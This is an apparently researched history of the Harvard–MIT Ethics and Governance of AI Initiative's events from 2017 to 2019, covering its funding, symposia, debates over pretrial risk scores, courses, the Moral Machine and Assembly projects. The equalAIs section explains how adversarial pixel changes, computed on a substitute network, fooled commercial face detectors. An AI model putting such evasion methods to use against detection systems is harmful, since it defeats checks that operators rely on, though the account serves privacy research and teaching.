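# Public events of the Harvard–MIT Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative, 2017–2019

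## The 2017 fund and its first public gatherings

The Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative was a joint programme of two university centres in Cambridge, Massachusetts. It began in 2017, used donors' money to research how automated systems affect people's lives, and gave grants to other organisations doing similar work. It also held talks, panels, classes and project presentations, where outsiders could learn what its members thought about the use of risk scores in court, self-driving cars and software that selects the news.

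One of the two centres, the Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society at Harvard, grew out of the law school and studies the internet and the rules that govern it. Creative Commons, the system of free copyright licences, started there. The other centre, the MIT Media Lab, builds experimental technology. At the start of 2017 it had 27 research groups, with projects as varied as powered prosthetic ankles and imaging around corners. Its director was the entrepreneur and investor Joi Ito.

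### Who paid and who decided

On 10 January 2017, a group of donors announced the $27 million Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund. LinkedIn founder Reid Hoffman and Omidyar Network, the philanthropic investment firm of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, each committed $10 million, according to the launch statement (Omidyar Network, 2017). The Knight Foundation, which supports journalism and the arts, added $5 million. The Hewlett Foundation and Raptor Group founder James Pallotta contributed $1 million each.

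In a 2022 evaluation of the Initiative for The Miami Foundation, Etulain, Barry and Horváth of the research firm Caribou Digital give a lower total of $26 million and leave Pallotta out. The launch figure includes commitments, while the later one is for money raised, so the gap may mean only that Pallotta's pledge went unpaid or uncounted.

At the launch, a small governing board of donors and centres was meant to make the awards. Knight Foundation's *AI Fund FAQ* names eight "principals", including four from the two centres: Ito and Tenzin Priyadarshi from the Media Lab, and Urs Gasser and Jonathan Zittrain from Berkman Klein. Three others represented the donors, and the eighth, Danielle Citron, a law professor at the University of Maryland, belonged to neither group. Some of the people governing the money therefore expected to spend it from the start, and the two centres went on to receive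 more than half of what the Fund awarded.

The Miami Foundation, a community charity that already managed funds for Knight, took on the accounts and daily administration. In October 2017 the Initiative set up a steering committee of 18 members, six of whom could vote, to advise on grants and procedure. The committee hired a director, Tim Hwang, who had spent two years on Google's public policy team developing the company's positions on AI.

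Etulain and colleagues report that project selection was meant to reflect a "Silicon Valley mindset", with quick decisions made as opportunities came up and little formal process. At first there was no open call, and grantees came through Hwang's contacts and those of the two centres. This fit Ito's description of the venture to MIT News as a "dynamic network" rather than a new institution. Hwang told VentureBeat in 2017 that, because investment was pouring into AI, the Fund had to decide where to put its money by asking what would be "systematically underinvested in to public detriment". Hwang's examples included tools for auditing the risk scores that vendors sell to courts, and federated learning, a way of training models that leaves most personal data on people's own devices.

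### The choice of near-term risks

Zittrain, a law professor and co-founder of Berkman Klein, gave the launch its central idea. In the Omidyar Network statement, Zittrain said that the many uses of AI had in common "a shift of reasoning and judgment away from people". Zittrain said this shift is sometimes welcome, because it frees people for other things, but at other times it "decouples big decisions from human understanding and accountability". Zittrain wanted the centres to promote technologies that protect human autonomy and dignity. Autonomy here means people's power to decide for themselves. The Initiative's texts also use the word, sometimes within a few lines, for machines acting without human direction, which can leave people with less power to decide.

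In *Get Smart*, published in The Harvard Crimson in February 2017, Gasser, Berkman Klein's executive director, said that the center was "less focused on the longer-term risks of 'Big AI'", meaning the human-like intelligence of science fiction, and more concerned with systems that already affected people's lives. The questions included whether judges and banks use algorithms that treat minorities unfairly, and whether AI on social media promotes fake news. Gasser did not argue that the distant risks were unreal, but gave priority to questions that lawyers and social scientists could start on at once by studying existing courts, companies and users.

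The list of topics followed from that. Berkman Klein Center's *Annual Report Academic Year 2016–2017* has autonomous vehicles, social and criminal justice, and media and information quality, with global governance, inclusion and transparency as themes that cut across them. On its website the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative later settled on three domains, which it called "among the most impactful, near-term arenas" for automation and machine learning:

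- **AI and justice** asked which laws and institutions should govern automated decisions in public administration, and whether models of cause and effect could change the part that automation plays in criminal justice.
- **Information quality** asked how to measure the influence of machine learning on public debate, and how platforms and the public might govern it together.
- **Autonomy and interaction** took over from autonomous vehicles. It asked what moral intuitions people bring to machines that act on their own, and how engineers could build those intuitions in. The Media Lab already had a project of this kind, the Moral Machine, an online survey about dilemmas for self-driving cars.

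### AI Advance, May 2017

The first large gathering, AI Advance, was for the two centres' own people. It brought 120 faculty members, researchers, students and fellows to Harvard Law School on 15 May 2017 to find collaborators and begin to design research. According to the event page, Berkman Klein Center's *AI Advance*, participants used "AI" broadly to mean complex decision-making algorithms that run on public and private data, rather than in the strict computer science sense. The term covered insurers' risk analyses, the scores that some courts consult in sentencing, and the software that orders social media feeds.

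Joho the Blog's *AI Advance opening* contains the writer David Weinberger's live notes on the talks. The notes paraphrase the speakers, and Weinberger warns that they omit some points and garble others, so they are useful for following the general argument but unreliable for exact quotations.

Zittrain began by saying that when the internet was new, lawyers reached it first and believed they could reason their way to good policy, and that more kinds of people should take part this time. Zittrain then asked whether a defendant should still be able to insist on a human judge, even if that meant being misjudged, when a machine would judge more fairly. Zittrain also raised local norms, imagining a road sign that warns drivers entering Texas that their autonomous cars will no longer brake for pedestrians.

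Four short talks followed. Finale Doshi-Velez, a computer scientist, argued for models whose workings people can understand. Doshi-Velez answered the usual objection, that an opaque model may perform better, by saying that in most cases nobody has fully specified what "better" means. For example, a patient may want to control her weight as well as her glucose level, and a physician can see things that no one coded into the model. Vikash Mansinghka, who led MIT's Probabilistic Computing project, had a related complaint about computers' famous victories at chess and Go. Games have clear winners, Mansinghka said, unlike questions such as whether a nutrition programme that worked in Southeast Asia deserves a trial in Africa. Mansinghka's group was building software for such questions that offers partial answers and hints to a human analyst.

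Nadya Peek of the Media Lab said that automated manufacturing benefits those who can afford the infrastructure. Apple can set up a repeatable process for milling parts, while a student who wants to make a single object struggles to get the machines to work together. John Palfrey, a former head of Berkman Klein, now chaired the Knight Foundation, one of the Initiative's donors. He said that the centres did their best work when they joined theory to practice and built things, but that four months after the launch they had not yet defined their research questions well enough.

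In the discussion, Ethan Zuckerman of the Media Lab described his colleague Joy Buolamwini's work on face-recognition systems that fail on people of colour, partly because the systems relied on sets of mostly white, male faces. He recommended better test data and co-design, in which engineers work with the people a system will affect. Co-design came up again in a later session, which Weinberger covered in *Perspectives on community and AI* on Joho the Blog. Lionel Brossi, who had moved from Argentina to Chile, recommended more co-design. Chelsea Barabas, the moderator, had seen such projects backfire when researchers collected a great deal of data and then left. The session did not settle how to avoid this without making the work too expensive.

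Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist at the research institute Data & Society, and Hwang had asked designers of AI products what they felt responsible for. The designers named users' trust in their good intentions, privacy, long-term adoption, and accuracy. None mentioned social justice, though Elish thought one could translate between the language of justice and the language of accuracy.

Yarden Katz, a fellow at Berkman Klein and a systems biologist at Harvard Medical School, criticised the use of the term "AI". Katz said it had been a dirty word until recently and now looked like a branding strategy for Silicon Valley. Katz argued that policy would do better to ask who controls the code and the data, whether outsiders can inspect a system, and who sets the measure of success. Someone in the audience objected that something real had changed, since people were handing machines tasks that once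 required good human judgment. Katz answered that insurers had been doing this for years with programs that nobody called AI. The answer is fair, and it also explains why the organisers had defined the term so loosely, since a strict definition would have excluded many of the scoring systems that Gasser worried about.

### The Rio symposium, November 2017

In July, the annual symposium of AI Now, a research group that the Fund supported, took place at the Media Lab. Etulain and colleagues report that 299 people attended the public part and 2,310 watched the livestream. The Global Symposium on AI and Inclusion followed on 8–10 November at the Museum of Tomorrow in Rio de Janeiro. Berkman Klein organised it with the Institute for Technology and Society of Rio de Janeiro (ITS Rio), on behalf of a worldwide network of internet research centres. According to ITS Rio's *Global Symposium*, the Fund,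 Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC) and the Open Society Foundations paid for it.

More than 170 invited participants came from over 40 countries. The hosts wanted them to consider AI from the perspective of people it tends to leave out: poor communities, women, young people, ethnic minorities, people with disabilities, and much of the Global South. The Berkman Klein Center's *IDRC Global Symposium on AI & Inclusion Outputs* (2018) records the event in detail. The organisers wrote it to inform IDRC's research agenda.

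The two keynote speakers hardly agreed on what the problem was. Ansaf Salleb-Aouissi, a computer scientist at Columbia University, proposed developing knowledge of AI through education, deciphering the models, de-identifying the data, and de-biasing both data and algorithms. Nishant Shah, co-founder of the Centre for Internet & Society in Bangalore, objected to the "and" in "AI and inclusion" because it treats AI as the technical matter and inclusion as the human one, as if neither had problems until the two were combined. Shah argued that inclusion has its own history, and gave the example of upper-caste women in India who trained as midwives and then refused to treat women of lower castes.

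Participants in later sessions agreed more with Shah. In a workshop on algorithms, participants argued that "un-biasing" a data set makes no sense because some bias always remains. On the last day, others asked whether designers should instead state their biases openly. Sasha Costanza-Chock of MIT described airport body scanners that sort passengers into two genders and send anyone who fits neither category to be patted down. One could add more kinds of bodies to the database, but one could also ask whether the scanner should exist and whether people have a right to stay out of such a system.

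The symposium's main conclusion was that inclusion, as usually practised, puts the work on people who have been left out, because they must take part in something that others designed. The organisers instead proposed self-determination, in which communities steer the systems and policies that affect them. They also concluded that action and research must happen at the same time, and that projects should draw on several disciplines and regions.

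Participants disagreed about the means. Kathleen Siminyu, of the company Africa's Talking, said that Kenyan engineers had ideas but lacked capital, and the notes mention Swahili language software that remained a pet project for lack of funding. Others thought culture was a bigger obstacle than money. Alison Gillwald of Research ICT Africa wanted firm regulation of a kind she thought the internet lacked, while Chinmayi Arun of the Centre for Communication Governance considered internet governance a useful model. Several people from the Global South said that their countries were still in an "excitement phase" and that people there heard little about the risks.

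The results were thin as a programme of action. The proposals ranged from a mailing list and a collection of case studies to an ethical oath for engineers, and much of the record consists of research questions. The largest group of these questions concerned basic definitions, which the organisers attributed to the audience's academic leanings. Palfrey's complaint from May still held. In December, Gasser, Arun and others took the findings to the Internet Governance Forum, a yearly United Nations meeting. Digital Watch's *Artificial Intelligence and inclusion* (2017) reports that Gasser said there that it was urgent not to miss the window of opportunity.

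### Lunches, weekly sessions and recordings

Smaller events kept the Initiative visible between the large ones. In April 2017, Ito and Iyad Rahwan, who led the Media Lab group behind the Moral Machine, spoke in Berkman Klein's existing lunch series. The event page, Berkman Klein Center's *AI & Society* (2017), offers audio and video of the talk and a podcast with audio of all the center's events. In September, according to Berkman Klein Center's *Annual Report Academic Year 2017–2018* (2020), Monika Bickert, Facebook's head of global policy management, discussed content moderation with Zittrain in public, then with Berkman Klein members in a smaller session. On 10 October, the lunch series featured a panel on algorithms in the justice system.

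The two centres also held a weekly joint session on AI. Weinberger sat in on several in the autumn of 2017 and posted notes, including *A Harm-reduction framework for algorithmic accountability* (Joho the Blog, 2017). At these sessions, Berkman Klein's Youth and Media team tried out teaching materials on AI and asked for corrections, and Stefania Druga, a Media Lab student, reported on 27 children who had played with talking devices such as Amazon's Alexa. Most of the older children thought the devices were smarter than themselves.

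At another session J. Nathan Matias described an experiment with the moderators of a Reddit news forum with 14 million subscribers. The moderators feared that if readers fact-checked a dubious story, the extra activity would lead Reddit's algorithm to promote it. Matias tested two messages, one asking readers to check the facts and one also asking them to vote down what they could not verify. The first message lowered the average ranking of the articles. Weinberger's notes report a benefit from the second message in one sentence and none in the next, and Weinberger admits to being unsure.

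The larger events were also recorded. Berkman Klein published photos and videos from AI Advance, and ITS Rio posted videos of the Rio symposium's opening, public panel and three of its working sessions.

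## Talks and classes on algorithmic justice and autonomy, 2017–2019

The lunch panel of 10 October 2017, "Programming the Future of AI: Ethics, Governance, and Justice", discussed whether courts should use statistical scores to decide who waits for trial in jail. The Initiative continued to examine this question for the next two years. Many American judges consult a risk assessment tool, which estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or face a new arrest, and some also consult one at sentencing. The Berkman Klein Center offers audio and video of the panel. Weinberger again took notes and warned that they might contain errors.

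### The panel on court scores

Chris Bavitz, managing director of Harvard's Cyberlaw Clinic, moderated. Christopher Griffin, research director of Harvard Law School's Access to Justice Lab, was the panelist most favorable to the scores, according to Weinberger in *Algorithmic fairness*. Griffin asked what courts would use instead, since human judges also have failings. Harvard Gazette's *When machines rule, should humans object?* adds his view that a well-functioning system could narrow the gaps in bail decisions between racial groups and between jurisdictions. Griffin did not want the score to decide the case, and said a judge can see the factors behind it and ignore the recommendation if they look biased. He left it to public debate how much risk a community should tolerate and how much jailing it should pay for.

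Margo Seltzer, a computer scientist and co-director of Berkman Klein, wanted every system to explain its output in plain language that would fit on about an index card. She thought people distrusted algorithms partly because they wrongly believed humans were unbiased. She also thought a judge who understood a model might decide more fairly than either the judge or the model alone. She accepted that companies might build such models but objected to keeping them secret. She asked whether people would take a pill if they had no idea how it worked. Zittrain replied that people do it all the time, and Cynthia Dwork pointed out that those patients rely on testing, not transparency.

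Dwork, who had begun formally studying fairness in classification some years earlier, was less keen on explanations. Even simple rules for spotting poisonous mushrooms can be hard to follow in combination. When an algorithm is a trade secret, cryptography can be used to prove that it has a given property without disclosing it. Choosing the property was the harder problem. Dwork said everything else would become much easier if we knew which people ought to be treated alike, and she expected research to approach that measure of similarity through successive guesses.

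Zittrain worried most about the data. An arrest depends partly on the officer, so a biased officer's arrests bias any score that counts them. When a prisoner's answer is unclear, interviewers guess, and the tool then treats the guess as a fact. He also told the audience he had "yet to hear an argument" for courts buying the tools from private vendors. Even a good tool troubled him, because judges who saw only the borderline cases might lose their skill, while the software kept learning from decisions made before it was introduced.

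### How one score can be both fair and unfair

An example with invented numbers, not taken from the panel, shows why Dwork's question is so hard. Groups A and B each have 1,000 defendants, and police later rearrest 500 people in group A and 200 in group B. A tool's high-risk flag means the same thing in both groups, because police rearrest 60% of flagged defendants and 10% of the others in each. For that to hold, the tool must flag 800 people in group A and 200 in group B.

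| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flag, then rearrest | 480 | 120 |
| Flag, no rearrest | 320 | 80 |
| No flag, then rearrest | 20 | 80 |
| No flag, no rearrest | 180 | 720 |
| Share wrongly flagged among those never rearrested | 320 of 500 (64%) | 80 of 800 (10%) |

A defender of the tool can correctly say that a judge may interpret a flag the same way for defendants in either group. A critic can also correctly say that a member of group A who will not be rearrested is more than six times as likely to be flagged as a similar member of group B. Better programming would not remove this conflict, because the groups have different rearrest rates. Jon Kleinberg and other researchers had proved that a conflict of this kind is unavoidable unless the groups have equal rates or the predictions are perfect.

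Now suppose that half of each group commits a new offence, and that police catch every offender in group A but only two in five in group B. Rearrests again come to 500 and 200, so every figure in the table stays the same. The 300 offenders whom police never caught in group B count as successes. An analyst could not tell from the court's data which of the two scenarios was true, so the score measures policing as well as conduct. This was Zittrain's complaint about arrests, and it is a more serious problem than the conflict between definitions of fairness, because that conflict is visible in the data.

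### Advice to Massachusetts, and a case for diagnosis

Thirty days after the panel, Dwork, Zittrain and Bavitz joined eight other Harvard and MIT researchers in writing to the state's lawmakers. The Massachusetts Senate had just passed a bill requiring a risk assessment tool at the pretrial stage, with a single sentence on testing it for bias. Barabas, Bavitz and colleagues (2017), in *An Open Letter to the Members of the Massachusetts Legislature*, conceded that such tools "may have a place" in criminal justice and might sometimes improve on existing practice. They asked the state to study five matters, preferably before it mandated anything:

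- how to limit bias, including bias from facts such as housing or employment that stand in for race and class;
- how to check predictions regularly against results, with outside oversight;
- how to train judges and others to read the scores;
- how to separate different risks, since a person who may miss court because of mental illness is not a person likely to commit violence;
- whether to build a tool or buy one, and on what terms.

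On training, they noted that the point at which a score becomes "high risk" is "a matter of policy, not math". On buying, they drew a comparison with electronic voting machines, as Zittrain had on the panel. Many local governments bought the machines after the disputed election of 2000 and were still stuck, nearly twenty years later, with unreliable equipment and vendors who obstructed audits.

The letter treated the tools as predictors that needed better rules, but some of its signatories were already arguing that prediction was the wrong use for them. *Interventions over Predictions* (Barabas, Dinakar et al., 2017), a paper for a February 2018 conference, proposed using data to find out what reduces crime. Its other authors were Ito, Zittrain and Madars Virza of the Media Lab.

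They begin their case with the history of these assessments. The first, in the 1920s, were clinical interviews meant to find a treatment for each offender. In the 1970s, as faith in rehabilitation collapsed, statisticians replaced the interviews with tools based on regression, a method that weights a set of facts to best predict an outcome. These tools relied on fixed facts such as age and criminal record. Later versions added things a programme might change, such as drug use or unemployment, but still used regression, which can show that a fact is correlated with rearrest without showing that it causes rearrest.

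The paper illustrates the danger with a borrowed example. Heavy policing in a neighbourhood produces both more rearrests and resentment of the police. Resentment therefore predicts rearrest well, and an assessment may list it as a need for therapy. But therapy would leave the heavy policing in place, and the arrests would continue. The paper argues that machine learning makes this worse, since it searches more facts for patterns and takes even less account of why they hold.

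They recommend causal inference instead, which estimates the effect of changing one thing. The cleanest method is to assign a programme at random and compare those who got it with those who did not. Where a court cannot do that, researchers can match similar defendants who received different treatment, as one Florida study of electronic monitoring did. They give machine learning the smaller role of suggesting factors for such studies to test. They admit that randomised trials are rare in criminal justice (one survey found them in 16% of evaluations) and that withholding help from a control group raises ethical problems, though medicine has rules for handling these.

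The proposal is less complete when applied to the bail hearing. A trial of a certain kind of supervision can show that it works, but the judge must still decide that day whether the defendant goes home. The paper argues that bail is an intervention too, and cites evidence that high bail, which often leads to detention, increases reoffending in the long run. This is a strong argument against cash bail, but judges would still have to guess who will come back to court.

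### The courses, and Mullainathan against Ochigame

Ito and Zittrain taught these disputes to students from both universities. Their 2018 course, a broad survey, also served the professionals in the Assembly program. *The Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Ito and Zittrain, 2018) lists an opening weekend in February and six Tuesday evenings at the Media Lab, on topics from liability for autonomous machines to credit scoring and the future of trucking. The instructors warned students in the syllabus that they might record or stream parts of the class. Evers (2018) posted a video series with the course's title on the Media Lab's site on 19 June 2018.

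The public material for the 2019 course appears to be written only. In *Applied Ethical and Governance Challenges in AI (Spring 2019)*, Bowers (2019) outlines a plan to cover fairness, interpretability and attacks that trick a model with doctored inputs, with one class each on the causes, effects and remedies of each problem. Samantha Bates, a teaching assistant, summarised the readings, and Ito posted her summaries with his own comments as *Applied Ethical and Governance Challenges in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. His comments grew more pessimistic during the term. After the first part he wrote that "we have no idea how to define fairness", and after the second he mentioned despair.

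The guests at the remedies class on fairness were Sendhil Mullainathan, an economist at the University of Chicago, and Rodrigo Ochigame, an MIT doctoral student who later published an attack on the Initiative's ties to industry. Ito (2019) recalled "a lively debate". Bates's notes summarise the papers the two men brought but do not record the debate.

Mullainathan's paper, written with Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig and Cass Sunstein, argues that algorithms make discrimination easier to prove. A manager who turns down a woman can invent a respectable reason afterwards, or may not know that her sex affected the decision. An investigator cannot test how the manager would have decided if one fact had been different, but can change an algorithm's inputs one at a time until the source of a biased result appears. The paper also defends giving algorithms data on race and sex in some settings. If managers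 habitually overrate men, a program without data on sex cannot detect that bias and will reproduce it, while a program with the data may correct for it.

Ochigame objected to the idea that a formula can capture fairness. He argues in his paper that people have tried to write such formulas since about 1700, and that every attempt reflected the politics of its time. Today's researchers inherit concepts such as risk, classification and utility from those attempts and take them for granted. They train "fair" algorithms on records that unfair institutions made. On this view, predictive policing software forecasts where police will go rather than where crime will occur, even if its formula is made fairer.

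Ito thought the dispute depended on whether a rearrest is better evidence about the person or about the police. The illustration above supports Ochigame on this point. Mullainathan's investigator could change any input to that score and learn exactly how it treats the two groups, but would still not find the 300 offenders whom police never caught. Finding them requires a measure of offending that does not come from arrests. Similarly, a program can correct the managers' ratings only if it has evidence of performance from another source. But Ochigame's argument is weaker as advice to a court, because a judge without a score reads the same arrest record, and nobody can audit the judge. Mullainathan agreed to return for a longer talk with Ito's research group on AI in law.

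### The 2019 statement against the tools

By summer, several signatories of the Massachusetts letter had given up on fixing the scores. On 30 June 2019, Barabas, Dinakar, Ito and Zittrain were among 18 researchers, including Ochigame, who sent a state commission in Illinois the statement *Technical Flaws of Pretrial Risk Assessments Raise Grave Concerns* (2019). The four had said in 2017 that success would depend on design and implementation, but they now wrote that the technical problems "cannot be resolved" and recommended other reforms. According to the Berkman Klein Center's page of the same title (2019), a later version had 27 signatories and also went to officials in California, Los Angeles and Missouri. The Partnership on AI, an industry-backed group, issued a separate statement on California's bail bill.

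Their first main criticism was that the tools relied on bad data. They cited research in which Black Americans were 235% more likely than whites to be arrested for marijuana at age 27, despite using it at similar rates. The second criticism was that the tools measure the wrong thing, or something too rare to predict. Judges must by law consider the risk of flight and serious danger, but many tools predict any missed hearing or any arrest. Arrests for violence before trial are so rare that the most accurate forecast would be that nobody will be violent. In the data behind the Public Safety Assessment, a widely known tool, 92% of people flagged for violence had no such arrest.

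In the same finding, about 8% of people with a flag were arrested for violence, compared with about 2% of people without one. That fourfold difference means the flag carries some information, and the signatories went too far in writing that current tools cannot distinguish one person's risk of violence from another's. Law360's *Risk Assessment Tools Are Not A Failed 'Minority Report'*, a reply to similar criticism, argues that the tools estimate relative risk and should be judged by how well they rank people.

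The results on that test are modest. The Pretrial Justice Institute's *The Case Against Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (2020) gives the Public Safety Assessment a score of 0.644 for predicting missed court dates, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. A judge could reasonably use such a ranking to decide who gets a text message reminder, but it is a poor reason to jail someone, especially when 92 in 100 flags for violence are false alarms.

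New Jersey and the federal courts still used the tools before trial in 2025. Illinois abolished cash bail in 2023, and its Pretrial Fairness Act lets judges consult a validated tool but forbids them to deny release based on the score alone. This approach is closer to what the researchers asked of Massachusetts in 2017 than to what they told Illinois in 2019.

### Explanations a person can use

Seltzer and Dwork had also briefly discussed a question that came up again in the 2019 course. Seltzer said that someone refused a loan might not understand all the factors involved but could perhaps learn of one to work on. Dwork answered that finding an easy way to get a different outcome is not the same as finding out why the bank refused the loan.

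Sandra Wachter, a lawyer at the Oxford Internet Institute, discussed with the class a proposal that built on Seltzer's side of that exchange. Ito and Bates (2019) posted their notes on the session in March. Wachter and her co-authors asked what a person needs to challenge or change a decision, rather than how to define "interpretable." They proposed giving the person a counterfactual explanation, which states what would have had to be different for the decision to go the other way. In the notes' example, a bank's algorithm turns down an applicant who earns $30,000 a year, and the explanation is that an income of $45,000 would have secured the loan. This gives the applicant useful information without revealing anything about how the bank's model works. They thought such explanations would go beyond what European data protection law required and could lay the groundwork for a legal right to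 explanation.

The method supports human autonomy because it gives people something to act on. Wachter acknowledged that it also has limits. Each explanation covers one decision and a few facts, so many of them together may suggest bias but cannot rule it out. The best explanation also varies from person to person, since one applicant could find a better job and another could more easily pay off a debt. The difficulty is greater in court, where a defendant who hears that two fewer arrests would have meant release cannot undo the arrests, though a lawyer might contest them.

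The class then discussed *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which Wisconsin's supreme court let judges consider a risk score at sentencing because they also weigh other evidence. Bates noted that such a score is less personal than it looks, because it is based on how a group of similar offenders behaved.

### The Moral Machine

The Initiative's best-known work on autonomous machines polled the public on the decisions those machines should make. Ito (2016) credited Rahwan with the phrase "society in the loop", the idea that engineers could ask people what a self-driving car should do in a dilemma and train machines to match their answers. Visitors to the Moral Machine website saw a car whose brakes had failed and chose whom it would kill, such as its passengers or the pedestrians ahead. The victims varied in number, age, sex, fitness and social status, as well as in whether they were human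 and whether they were crossing legally. By the time Ito and Rahwan spoke at Harvard in April 2017, the site had collected 28 million decisions, according to the Berkman Klein Center.

Edmond Awad, Rahwan and colleagues published the results in *Nature* in 2018 as *The Moral Machine Experiment*, which covered almost 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Respondents most strongly preferred sparing people over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The preference for the young was much weaker in a group of mostly Asian and Middle Eastern countries. Respondents favoured high-status characters more strongly where incomes were more unequal.

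The main objection to applying these findings is that a preference's popularity does not give engineers the authority to build it into a car. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving had already ruled out choosing victims by age. The survey's sample was also self-selected, and its scenarios assume that a car can identify everyone involved and predict who will die, which real cars cannot do. The survey is still good evidence of what people say about such dilemmas and how much they disagree.

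### Matias's test of a live algorithm

In a talk to the weekly joint session in October 2017, J. Nathan Matias drew a grid with fairness on one axis and benefit or harm on the other, according to Weinberger's notes (2017). He said researchers can calculate fairness and accuracy from data, but can learn whether a system helps or harms people only by putting it to use. Instagram restricted hashtags that promoted self-harm in 2012, for example, and researchers later found that some of the self-harm communities had become more active. Matias wanted independent safety testing for social technology, similar to the testing of electrical goods. His project, CivilServant, ran experiments together with online communities.

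One was the Reddit experiment whose result Weinberger could not determine. *Influencing recommendation algorithms to reduce the spread of unreliable news* (Matias, 2023), the published version, clarifies that result. Moderators of the world news forum listed sites they considered often inaccurate, mostly tabloids such as the *Daily Mail* and the *New York Post*. When someone posted a link to one, software randomly assigned the discussion to receive the fact-checking message, the version that also mentioned voting, or no message. The analysis covers 1,104 discussions between December 2016 and February 2017. Every four minutes, the software also recorded where 516 of the articles ranked in Reddit's top 300.

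Both messages led readers to post more links to evidence, and both lowered the articles' vote scores. At its peak, the effect of the plain request to check facts was to lower articles by an average of 25 places, enough to take one off the front page. The message that mentioned voting had no detectable effect on rank.

Matias had shared the moderators' fear and predicted the opposite result. His preregistered test found no clear effect in either direction. The 25-place drop comes from a later analysis that accounted for articles in the experiment competing with one another in the same ranking. That finding therefore needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it, also because Reddit has changed its algorithm before. Still, the experiment gave the moderators evidence about a fear they could not otherwise check.

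A second project followed Twitter users who had received a copyright takedown notice. They posted less afterwards, and their activity kept falling through the 42 days of the study. Matias planned to test whether telling users about their rights would help, but had no results yet.

Someone at the talk asked about communities that do not want to change, and Matias said he worked with those that asked for help. He mentioned a 1970s essay in which the psychologist Donald Campbell worried that social experiments would hand power to whoever could afford to run them. Campbell proposed that communities do their own research and challenge one another's findings, and Matias thought computers had made that far more feasible.

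## The Assembly program and its demo days, 2018–2019

Palfrey told AI Advance in May 2017 that the two centres did their best work when they built things. Assembly, Zittrain's idea, was their main attempt to build things with outsiders. It brought professionals to Cambridge for about four months, taught them alongside students and had them build projects in teams. The pilot cohort in 2017 worked on digital security and, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *2017 Assembly Program*, asked how to move beyond a world in which virtually every computer and network is insecure. Only the 2018 and 2019 cohorts worked on AI.

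### From application to presentation

The 2018 programme had 15 to 20 places. In the call for applications, Berkman Klein Center's *Join Our 2018 AI Assembly Cohort!* (2017), the organisers sought machine learning specialists and app developers, as well as product managers, interface designers and public relations experts. The 2019 call, Berkman Klein Center's *Apply Now to Join Our Assembly Cohort in 2019!* (2018), added policy and law to the list.

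Participants in 2019 had to attend full-time for two weeks and half-time for another twelve. They spent the first two weeks getting to know one another, learning about the field and thinking up projects. Kasia Chmielinski, a government technologist in the 2018 cohort, called forming teams and choosing topics "controlled chaos", according to MIT Media Lab's *Inside the R&D of AI ethics*. The 2018 cohort also took Ito and Zittrain's course with the Harvard and MIT students.

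The teams then spent twelve weeks building, with help from mentors and an advisory board. The 2018 board included Kade Crockford of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and Mary Gray of Microsoft Research, and the security expert Bruce Schneier was a mentor. At the end, the teams presented their work to the board and hoped that industry would take it up.

Twelve weeks at half-time is six weeks of full-time work per person. In that time a team can make a prototype or a set of guidelines, but it can hardly test whether anyone makes better decisions as a result, which is the kind of test Matias had recommended to the weekly joint session.

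### The 2018 cohort

Berkman Klein Center's *Announcing the 2018 Assembly Cohort* lists 21 participants for the programme that began on 22 January 2018. Three worked at Google. Others came from UNICEF, the US Digital Service and OpenAI, including Jack Clark, OpenAI's strategy and communications director, who later co-founded Anthropic. The center's annual report gives a total of 19. The difference is probably Aaron Plasek and Bogdana Rakova, because the center's *2018 Assembly Fellowship* omits Plasek and lists Rakova as a mentor.

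The cohort finished six projects and presented them at the 2018 Assembly Showcase. The Berkman Klein Center highlighted three in its annual report. One was a playbook for cities that want to buy or build AI, a choice the Massachusetts letter had also asked lawmakers to study. The second, the Data Nutrition Project, designed a label for datasets. The third, equalAIs, altered photographs so that software could not find the faces in them.

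Face recognition software must find a face before it can match it to a name, and equalAIs interfered with this first step. A face detector is a neural network, a program that learns from examples, and it scores each picture by how likely it is to contain a face. For every pixel, the equalAIs software calculated whether raising or lowering its value would reduce the score, then changed the value slightly in that direction. If *x* is the picture and *S*(*x*) its score, the altered picture is *x* − ε · sign(∇*S*(*x*)), where ε is the size of the change.

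The changes can be hard to see and still have a large effect because there are so many of them. For example, a picture of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each contains 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. If each number moves by 0.01 and affects the score with a weight of 0.1, the score falls by 3,072 × 0.01 × 0.1, or about 3. On the log-odds scale that such networks commonly use, that could lower the probability of a face from 82% to 17%.

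The team could not look inside commercial detectors to make this calculation. According to the equalAIs code page, the team trained a substitute on photographs of faces and of ten other categories, used it to work out the changes, and then tried the altered pictures on other detectors. Many networks make similar mistakes, so an attack on one often works on another. MIT Media Lab's *EqualAIs* reports that the team fooled the major companies' face detection services.

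The equalAIs team acknowledges on its website that the tool protects only pictures a person alters before uploading them, not photographs that friends, shops or government agencies take. A company that discovers the trick can also retrain its detector to resist it. The team thought that even a tool that worked briefly would support a conversation about whether people should have a choice. The software also added a hidden message refusing consent to face detection, but the team had not yet released a way for other programs to read it. The team, the ACLU and other partners filed a public records request about face recognition at US Customs.

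### The Data Nutrition Project

The people who train a model often use data that someone else collected for another purpose, and they may not examine it first. Suppose a team trains software to recognise skin cancer, then tests it on 10,000 photographs from the same collection, 9,500 showing light skin and 500 showing dark skin. If the software correctly classifies 92% of the photographs of light skin and 60% of those of dark skin, it gets 9,040 right in all. The team sees an accuracy of just over 90% and may never notice that the software is wrong about 40% of the photographs of dark skin.

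The Data Nutrition Project wanted datasets to carry a label, as packaged food does, so that developers would see such gaps before training anything. Sarah Holland, Ahmed Hosny and three teammates described the first version in a 2018 paper, *The Dataset Nutrition Label*. They made a sample label for the news organisation ProPublica's Dollars for Docs data, which record payments from drug and device companies to American doctors. It had seven parts:

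| Part of the label | What it tells a developer |
|---|---|
| Metadata | The file's size, format, date and licence, and the share of empty cells |
| Provenance | Where the data came from, and whom to contact |
| Variables | What each column means |
| Statistics | The range, average and most common values of each column |
| Pair plots | How two chosen columns vary together |
| Probabilistic model | Artificial records from a statistical model of the data |
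| Ground truth correlations | How a column compares with outside data, such as the census |

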